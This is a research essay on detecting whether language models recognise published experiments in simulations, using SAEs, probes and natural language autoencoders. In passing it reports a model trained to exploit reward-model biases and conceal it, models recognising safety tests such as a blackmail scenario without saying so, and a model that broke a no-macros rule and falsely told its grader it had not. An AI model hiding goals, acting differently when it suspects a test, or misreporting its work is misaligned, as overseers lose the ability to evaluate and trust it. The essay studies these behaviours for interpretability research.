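SAEs are also good at exposing mistakes in a contrast set. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for detecting harmful requests responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts in their first dataset were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. Without the SAE, they might have trained a detector that scored well by relying on punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

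Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where an SAE feature for full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found that a linear probe could reveal the same problem when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, as the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks. This check is useful for anyone without a suitable SAE.

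Features can help find wrong labels too. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to respond to bad grammar but often did not match the labels. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them. In a contrast set of experiments, the prompts to reread first are those where a good feature does not match the label.

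A researcher with reliable labels for known and unknown scenarios should start with a linear probe, then use an SAE to check what the probe might have picked up by mistake. Starting with an SAE is more useful when the researcher has no labels or doesn't know what the model might be recognising.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE's dictionary can lack the right feature, and even a good feature needs a label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by turning activations into sentences. The work comes from Anthropic, and one of its lead researchers also led the comparison on 113 tasks.

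A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and outputs an activation. Training tries to minimise

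‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one.

Ordinary copies of the model can't describe activations at first, because they have never received one from a middle layer in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore wrote summaries of many text fragments, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

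In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more closely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. For the NLAs in the study, the share of variance explained by the reconstructions rose to between 60% and 80%.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions did become garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check for a code in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

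They also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to describe a mouse instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering Opus along the difference between the two results made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

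### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that did not appear in the text. Such errors did not become rarer as training went on. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, as were statements that recurred at several nearby tokens compared with those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was true.

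These error rates come from statements that the researchers could check against the input text. Statements about what the model recognises can't be checked this way. A test of prior knowledge has a further problem, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model and so has the same knowledge. If the activation represents only two people dividing some money, the verbaliser could add the connection to the ultimatum game from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle infer more than the activation contains. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to do this.

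Invented games would provide a control here too. Suppose the descriptions mention the ultimatum game for 50% of real ultimatum game prompts and for 40% of invented games about dividing money. Most of the mentions would then show only that the verbaliser associates dividing money with the ultimatum game.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 300-token prompt would produce about 150,000 tokens of text. It makes more sense to describe a few positions and use the results to design a test that takes less compute. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for some popular open models, so researchers don't always have to train their own.

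### A made-up study from Oxford

One experiment in the NLA study comes close to testing whether a model knows a particular piece of research. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had further trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

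Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE for this model on general text that did not mention the fictional paper. They applied the NLA to nine prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe, and read its description at the token where the model's answer began. Some descriptions mentioned biases of reward models, and a few named the Oxford study.

They also gave the tools to another AI system and asked it to find out why the model behaved strangely. This system could succeed with the NLA even without the training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Bricken and colleagues had previously found that a similar investigation could succeed when the SAE's training text included the documents about the fictional paper. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs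 tend to miss whatever is rare in their training text.

Since the Oxford paper was fictional, the verbaliser is very unlikely to have guessed its name. It must have got the name from the activation or from its own weights, which came from the model trained on the documents. Either way, the model had learned about the paper. But the result doesn't prove that the activation represented the paper while the model was writing an omelette recipe.

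The model's knowledge was also unusually strong, because the researchers had trained it on the paper's claims and then rewarded it for acting on them. Knowledge of a real bargaining study that appeared in a few training documents would be much harder to detect. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which came up only in NLAs for a layer just before the middle.

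### When a model recognises a test

There is much more research on whether models recognise that someone is testing them. Developers worry about this because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Similarly, a model in a simulation may recognise the experiment and behave as it expects participants to behave. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes reliably distinguished test prompts from ordinary use.

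*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could make this distinction at some layers of every model tested, while the models' answers only partly reflected it. The probe, trained on simple pairs of prompts, also worked on benchmarks it had not seen. The signal became clearer with *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. If recognition of experiments follows the same pattern, a search on a base model could underestimate what the chat model recognises.

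A model's activations can contain information that its written answers don't reflect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reworded test questions in ways that lowered the accuracy of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to below chance. A linear probe trained only on the original questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones. If a model in a simulation fails to name a disguised game, that is therefore weak evidence that the disguise worked.

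Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

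To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the descriptions. A response counted as showing recognition if at least one description did. More than 5% of responses showed recognition in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its output. In a comparison group of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, two (4%) showed recognition, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

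The comparison group is small, so two cases out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Counting a response as showing recognition when just one description is flagged also makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses with 50 descriptions each would count as showing recognition (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A rate of 6% or 7% in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of recognition, though a much higher rate would be hard to explain by false alarms.

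The method can also miss recognition. In the blackmail test, Opus mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the NLA detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could miss the relevant passage. But even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention did not show recognition, which is harder to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA's detection rates only to compare conditions.

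Their comparisons between conditions are more convincing. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is a good method for testing whether a disguised game still triggers recognition, since only the presentation of the task changes.

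### Suppressing the recognition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered Opus with a direction based on the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations, steering towards it increased the recognition measured by the NLA, and steering away reduced it. In three safety tests where recognition was common enough to measure a decline, steering more strongly away from the direction also made Opus mention tests less often. These experiments show that the NLA responds to the representation, but they didn't measure whether the steering made Opus behave worse.

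*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* shows that such steering also made models worse at telling tests from real conversations. Steering one way made them call almost everything a test, and steering the other way made them call almost nothing one. For example, a model might describe 80% of tests and 30% of real conversations as tests before steering, but only 10% and 5% afterwards. It would seem much less suspicious, but it would have lost most of its ability to distinguish between them. Strong steering also modestly reduced Llama 3.1 8B's general accuracy.

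Some evidence suggests that a representation the model doesn't mention can change its choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the prompt that implied a reward for even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers then edited the descriptions to include a penalty for even numbers, and steered the model with the resulting direction at a single token. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction, and Opus still always answered with a number.

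A simulation needs a similar experiment, in which the researcher changes what the model recognises and measures what the player does. But the effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar case. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead the grader, although it wrote nothing about this in its output.

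Nearly every simulation prompt looks artificial, so a model may represent an ultimatum game as a test of AI without connecting it to any published finding. It might then make a generous offer to look good to an evaluator, which would distort the simulation but would not be data leakage. A probe trained to distinguish published experiments from everyday conversations would mix up recognition of a test with recognition of a published experiment. Comparing published games with invented ones that look equally artificial would help to separate the two, and running a probe for test recognition on the same activations would show how much of the remaining signal comes from recognising a test.

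## Running the test on a generative simulation

Researchers have read SAE features while language models took part in simulated experiments, but no published study seems to have used these features to test for data leakage. In the closest study, Fan and colleagues investigated what drives simulated players and whether they could control it. They put 40 Llama 3.3 70B agents through two economic games and two creativity tasks. They read the model at layer 50 of 80 with Goodfire's SAE, which has 65,536 features labeled by Claude.

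In the ultimatum game, each agent had to accept or reject a share of 100 tokens. The three most active features were nearly the same for every agent:

- "Economic tradeoffs and payoff structures in social contexts"
- "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition"
- "Formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations"

"Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies" was further down the list. None of the labels that Fan and colleagues discuss names the ultimatum game or a paper about it.

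These features look like signs of recognition, but the agents' prompt included the statement that they were in an economic experiment "called the Ultimatum Game". Features for experiments and game theory could respond to that sentence even if the model had not learned how such games usually end. Distinguishing the two explanations would require removing the name and comparing the features with those for an invented game in the same format. Some of the other top features had little to do with the task. When the agents listed uses for a brick, the second most active feature was "The Russian word for brick".

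The steering results are more useful here, because they show that features at this layer can change what a player does. In the lottery, agents chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a prize or nothing. Without steering, they switched to the gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Boosting two features for risk-taking lowered this to about 75 tokens, and stronger boosting lowered it to between 65 and 70. Prompting was cruder, since describing the agents as "barely" risk-taking did nothing, while "slightly" made them gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the 50 they could have taken for certain.

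A linear probe gave finer control than the SAE and could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens. Asking the agents to reason step by step made their proposed uses for a brick more creative, but SAE steering did not.

Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer in the ultimatum game as altruistic, but a responder who cares only about money would accept it too. A leakage test has the same problem, since a change in a player's choices isn't enough to show why they changed.

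In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered Gemma 2B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The model defected with an average probability of 22% when steered towards a feature for sacrifice and 69% when steered away from it. Even slight steering with unrelated features could make the model output a word other than the two permitted moves, so anyone who uses random features as a control has to check that the model still outputs a permitted move.

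### Reading transcripts of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an SAE on a much larger simulation to study how a model's behaviour changed during training. They trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another.

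The SAE was trained on the activations of a different model, Gemma 3 27B. Yan and colleagues fed the transcripts to Gemma, recorded which features were active on the player's own text, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training. They then had a language model group related features into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly adopted Napoleon's persona.

To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed language models one passage from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the models' answers for 26 of 29 hypotheses based on groups of features, but for only 9 of 20 based on single features. Human readers benefited less, and even features they considered interesting and helpful could make them worse at a task.

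This is a good way to find patterns in long transcripts, but the features show only what Gemma represented while reading, not what the Qwen player recognised.

### Five versions of the naming game

The naming game that started the dispute about leakage would be a good place to try such a test. The following design is an illustration, and nobody is known to have run it. However, Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, has run versions of most of its parts without an SAE, using a benchmark called SILICA. The agents would play:

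1. the original game, in which both players gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't
2. a reworded game with the same payoffs, in which two radio operators each pick a channel
3. a reversed game, in which players gain 100 points if their words differ and lose 50 if they match
4. an invented game, in which matches pay in odd rounds and mismatches pay in even rounds
5. the original game with an extra line that names it and says that it is about how conventions form

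The reversed game is the most informative, because the payoffs and the advice from the literature no longer agree. Suppose two players have just matched on F, and one of them thinks that the next partner will choose F with probability p. The expected payoffs are now

F: 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

J: 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

At p = 0.6, F is worth 10 points and J is worth 40, the reverse of the original game. A player who expects everyone else to work this out too may as well choose at random. The payoffs can therefore justify repeating a matched word at most about half the time.

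Before the simulation, the researcher would choose the recognition features using other prompts, as described in earlier sections, and fix the layer, token position and threshold. In each round, the researcher would record whether the features are active just before the agent chooses. The researcher would also measure whether the model identifies the game when asked in a separate conversation, how often agents repeat a word after a match, and how many rounds the population needs to converge. The researcher should count repetition after a match rather than after a success, because a match is a failure in the reversed game.

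The model also has to be able to play the game. In Bin Tareaf's runs, Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under the standard prompt, but Gemma 2 9B always did. Gemma 2 9B also has public SAEs for three layers of its chat version, so it is a reasonable choice for a first attempt.

The options that agents choose from also need care. Bin Tareaf at first showed every agent the same ten names in the same order. Six models converged as soon as the benchmark's rule could detect it, and in the five with full records, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. This looked like recall of a known result, but the shared order had hidden some real negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to converge instead of 50. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) avoids a related problem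 by first checking that the model has no strong preference among the ten letters its agents choose from.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested models on Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants deliberately give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. It often stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

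The model clearly used the name, but it may have taken the name as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests a further check, which the study does not include, of giving a task the wrong name. In the naming game, the researcher could add the line about conventions to the reversed game. If agents then match more often and lose points as a result, the line is changing their behaviour, although they may still be treating it as an instruction.

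### Removing the recognition features

To test whether the agents use what they recognise, the researcher would ablate the recognition features while they play. For a feature with activity f and direction d, this means replacing the activation x with

x′ = x − fd

at every token of the prompt, since later tokens can read information from earlier ones. In the example from the first section, the activation was (2.0, 1.0) and one feature had direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 1.0. Removing it leaves (1.4, 0.2). Rebuilding the activation from the other feature alone would give (1.2, 0), because this also throws away the reconstruction error. The researcher would then be testing two changes at once.

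The control is to remove random features that are about as active on the same tokens. Several random sets are better than one, because any one set might happen to include an important feature. In every condition, the probabilities of F and J should still add up to nearly 1.

Suppose the researcher runs 20 populations per condition and gets these results (all the numbers are invented):

| Version | Features active | Identified when asked | Repeats after a match | Rounds to converge |
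| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 80% | 96% | 12 |
| Reworded | 75% | 45% | 94% | 13 |
| Reversed | 85% | 65% | 72% | 35 |
| Invented | 10% | 5% | 52% | never |
| Original, named | 95% | 100% | 97% | 11 |

The model seems to recognise the first three versions, and more often than its answers suggest. In the reversed game, agents repeat a matched word 72% of the time, which is more than the payoffs can justify. Next come the ablations:

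| Version | Nothing removed | Random features removed | Recognition features removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Reversed | 72% | 69% | 40% |

In the original game, removing the recognition features makes no difference. If the researcher had stopped there, it would have looked as though recognition played no part. In the reversed game, it lowers repetition by 29 percentage points compared with removing random features. If the rates vary between populations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of this difference is

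10 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.2

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to 35 points.

Confusion caused by the ablation is a poor explanation for the result. Confused agents would choose more or less at random and repeat about 50% of the time, but these agents fell to 40%, and the payoffs favour repeating less than half the time. The researcher could check further by asking the agents what a match pays while the features are still removed.

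The researcher could then conclude that the recognition features push this model towards keeping a matched word, even when doing so loses points. The convention in the original game would probably form without those features, because the payoffs lead to the same choice. The researcher could reasonably keep using the model to show that such a group can converge, but not to predict what happens when the incentives change.

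### The four possible outcomes

Results will rarely be this clear, so it helps to decide beforehand what each combination of results would mean. When the recognition features are active, "behaviour changed" in the table below means that ablating them changed the agents' choices more than ablating random features did. When they are inactive (f = 0), ablating them leaves the activation unchanged, so the comparison has to be between the original and reworded games.

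| Recognised? | Behaviour changed? | What the researcher can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | The features affect the choices. If the payoffs can't explain the original choices, leakage is a likely cause. |
| yes | no | The model represents the game as familiar, but there is no evidence that this matters here. |
| no | yes | The agents are sensitive to wording. The cause may be knowledge that the features missed or something unrelated to the literature. |
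| no | no | There is no sign of leakage. How reassuring this is depends on how often the test detects games the model certainly knows. |

The second outcome may be common. In *Bias Cascade*, the best model scored 0.847 for predicting the direction of effects from classic studies but only 0.453 for reproducing them in simulations.

Even the first outcome is weak evidence of where the knowledge came from, because the model may have learned a feature for coordination games as much from stories about people trying to fit in as from papers on conventions.

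### What ablation can miss

A null result from ablation is weak evidence, because the model may have more than one route to the same choice. Suppose it keeps a matched word if it either recognises a coordination game or works out the payoffs. In the original game, removing either route alone wouldn't change the choice, because the other would still produce it. The reversed game avoids this problem because the two routes lead to different choices.

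The model may also have backup routes for recognising the game. If the researcher removes a feature at layer 20, a later layer may be able to work out again from the remaining information that this is a coordination game. The researcher can check by asking the model to identify the game while the features are still removed. If it can, it still has the knowledge, and unchanged behaviour is little evidence of whether it uses that knowledge. Removing the direction from every layer, as Ferrando and colleagues did for unknown names, would block more of these routes but risk more damage.

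Knowledge that the dictionary doesn't cover also stays in place, because the ablation leaves the reconstruction error untouched. A linear probe trained on the full activations could supply another direction to remove. If removing that direction changes behaviour but removing the SAE features doesn't, and the model still understands the game, the features probably missed some of the knowledge.

The chosen features may also detect coordination games very well but have little effect on how the model plays them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that search SAEs for features matching a concept. Several agents found features that almost perfectly separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

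Removing a concept can also impair other abilities. When researchers steered models away from recognising tests, the models became worse at telling tests from real conversations. Similarly, a model without its concept of coordination may no longer understand why matching matters. Ablating random features only partly controls for this, since most of them have nothing to do with games. A stricter control would ablate features that the model needs to play the game but that don't identify it, such as those for points or for the other player, and measure how much its choices change.

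### Many agents and many rounds

A model may recognise a game only after several rounds, so the researcher should plot the features' activity by round and check whether behaviour changes after they become active. Ablating the features from that point in half of the populations would be a more direct test.

Like longer prompts, more rounds create more chances for a false alarm. With 24 agents and 30 rounds there are 720 readings, so even a 1% error rate makes at least one false alarm almost certain. A fair test compares whole runs of the simulation with whole runs of invented games that have the same number of agents and rounds. Yan and colleagues summarised each feature over a transcript in four ways: whether it was ever active, its highest activity, its average and its total. These measures can lead to different conclusions, so the researcher should choose one in advance.

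Agents in the same population also influence each other, so they don't count as independent observations. *Bias Cascade* treats the whole group as one unit for this reason. Suppose there are 10 populations of 24 agents, and the choices of any two agents in a population have a correlation of 0.5. The 240 agents are then worth only about

240 / (1 + 23 × 0.5) ≈ 19

independent ones. In simulations where agents exchange free text, recognition itself can spread. If one agent writes that this looks like a coordination game, the phrase becomes part of the prompts of the agents that read it.

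Averages over individual choices can hide an effect on the group. *Bias Cascade* gives an example with two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their first choice. The second player sees that choice and copies it if human, or chooses the opposite if simulated. In both cases each player chooses 1 half the time, but the human pair always matches in the second round and the simulated pair never does. Similarly, an ablation could leave every agent in a simulation choosing F as often as before but make the agents agree less often.

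Running hundreds of populations through a large model is slow, but a game this simple allows a shortcut. If there are two words and an agent sees its own word and its partner's word for up to the last three rounds, it can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 different memories. The researcher can record the probability of each word for each memory in two tables, one with the ablation and one without, and then use them to simulate as many populations as needed.

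*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses this approach with choice probabilities from four models and reports that it closely reproduced simulations with live models. If the prompt also shows scores or the round number, the researcher would have to check that leaving them out of the table makes little difference.

### Tests that don't need activations

Much of this design works without an SAE. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf ran twelve open models through five games, including versions whose payoffs no longer favour the published result. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was the best choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, when their partner can no longer retaliate, but here the model had nothing to gain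 by defecting. This is hard to explain unless accounts of the original game had some influence on the model.

The ultimatum game gave more ambiguous results. In the altered version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points anyway, so rejecting any lower offer earned more points. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained to reason, set the correct threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because people are often said to reject offers below about a third of the total.

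I'm not sure this is right, because Qwen3-32B showed no such threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised threshold should also appear. It may instead have understood the new payoffs only partly. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing, which follows neither the payoffs nor the published results.

Bin Tareaf reports that rewarding mismatches in the reversed naming game did not reverse the formation of conventions, and counts this as evidence that the finding is robust. If this means that the agents kept converging even when they lost points for it, we would also expect that from agents following a script.

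Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside of play, whether they recognised the games. The answers did not predict any of the behavioural measures. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models replay a game's result when they recognise the game. But with only twelve models, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

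Another remedy is to simulate an experiment before anyone has published its results. The researcher runs the study on people and on the model, then compares the model's accuracy on that study with its accuracy on similar published ones. Suppose the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect in 27 of 30 published experiments and 18 of 30 unpublished ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 51.

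Leakage would explain this gap, but so would a difference in difficulty, since journals tend to prefer large, clear effects. The comparison should therefore match the studies on the size of the effect in people. It also needs human participants, whom many researchers hoped to do without. But it tests whether the simulation can predict something new, which matters more to most users than recognition does.

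A researcher could also use a model whose training data is known. The model that Mahran and Simbeck trained on 37 novels was certainly not trained on any papers about bargaining, but a model that small probably couldn't follow the rules of a game. With a larger model, a researcher can search the training text for accounts of an experiment, although paraphrases are easy to miss.

Fine-tuning offers more control. A researcher could invent a game and write two sets of fictional papers about it, one reporting that players keep a winning word and one reporting that they abandon it. The researcher would then fine-tune each copy of the same model on one set, chosen at random. If the copies play as their papers describe, the papers must have caused the difference. The experiment would also be a good check on an SAE test, because the researcher would know exactly which copies had learned which finding.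 The main drawback, as with the fictional Oxford paper, is that the copies would probably know the findings much better than a model knows most real studies.

### When an SAE would be worth the effort

There are good reasons not to use an SAE. Researchers can instead change the payoffs, which directly tests whether agents follow them. This works on closed models, and Bin Tareaf needed only a consumer graphics card to do it. An SAE test requires a model with public weights and a suitable dictionary, and its most convincing result in the example above still depended on the reversed game. If recognition has little to do with behaviour, as SILICA's results hint, even a perfect recognition test would measure the wrong thing. If the researcher already knows which game to look for, a linear probe will probably detect it better.

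The best argument for using an SAE is that the researcher can ablate a feature in the model without changing the game or the prompt. Agents in the reversed game face a different problem, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to why agents acted as they did in the original. SAE features could also help to explain results that the altered payoffs do not, such as Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30. If a feature for the ultimatum game were active on those offers, and removing it moved the threshold towards 40, the memory explanation would become much more plausible.

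One of Bose's results would make a good first case. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and described the agent as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group on 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but on 3.8% with strings of invented symbols. We would expect this difference if the model connected the lines with the famous study, although it may also have found one task harder than the other. With Goodfire's SAE for this model, a researcher could look for features that respond to Asch's experiment but not to other studies of group pressure. The researcher could then remove those features and check whether the 46.2% rate falls more than it does when random features are removed.
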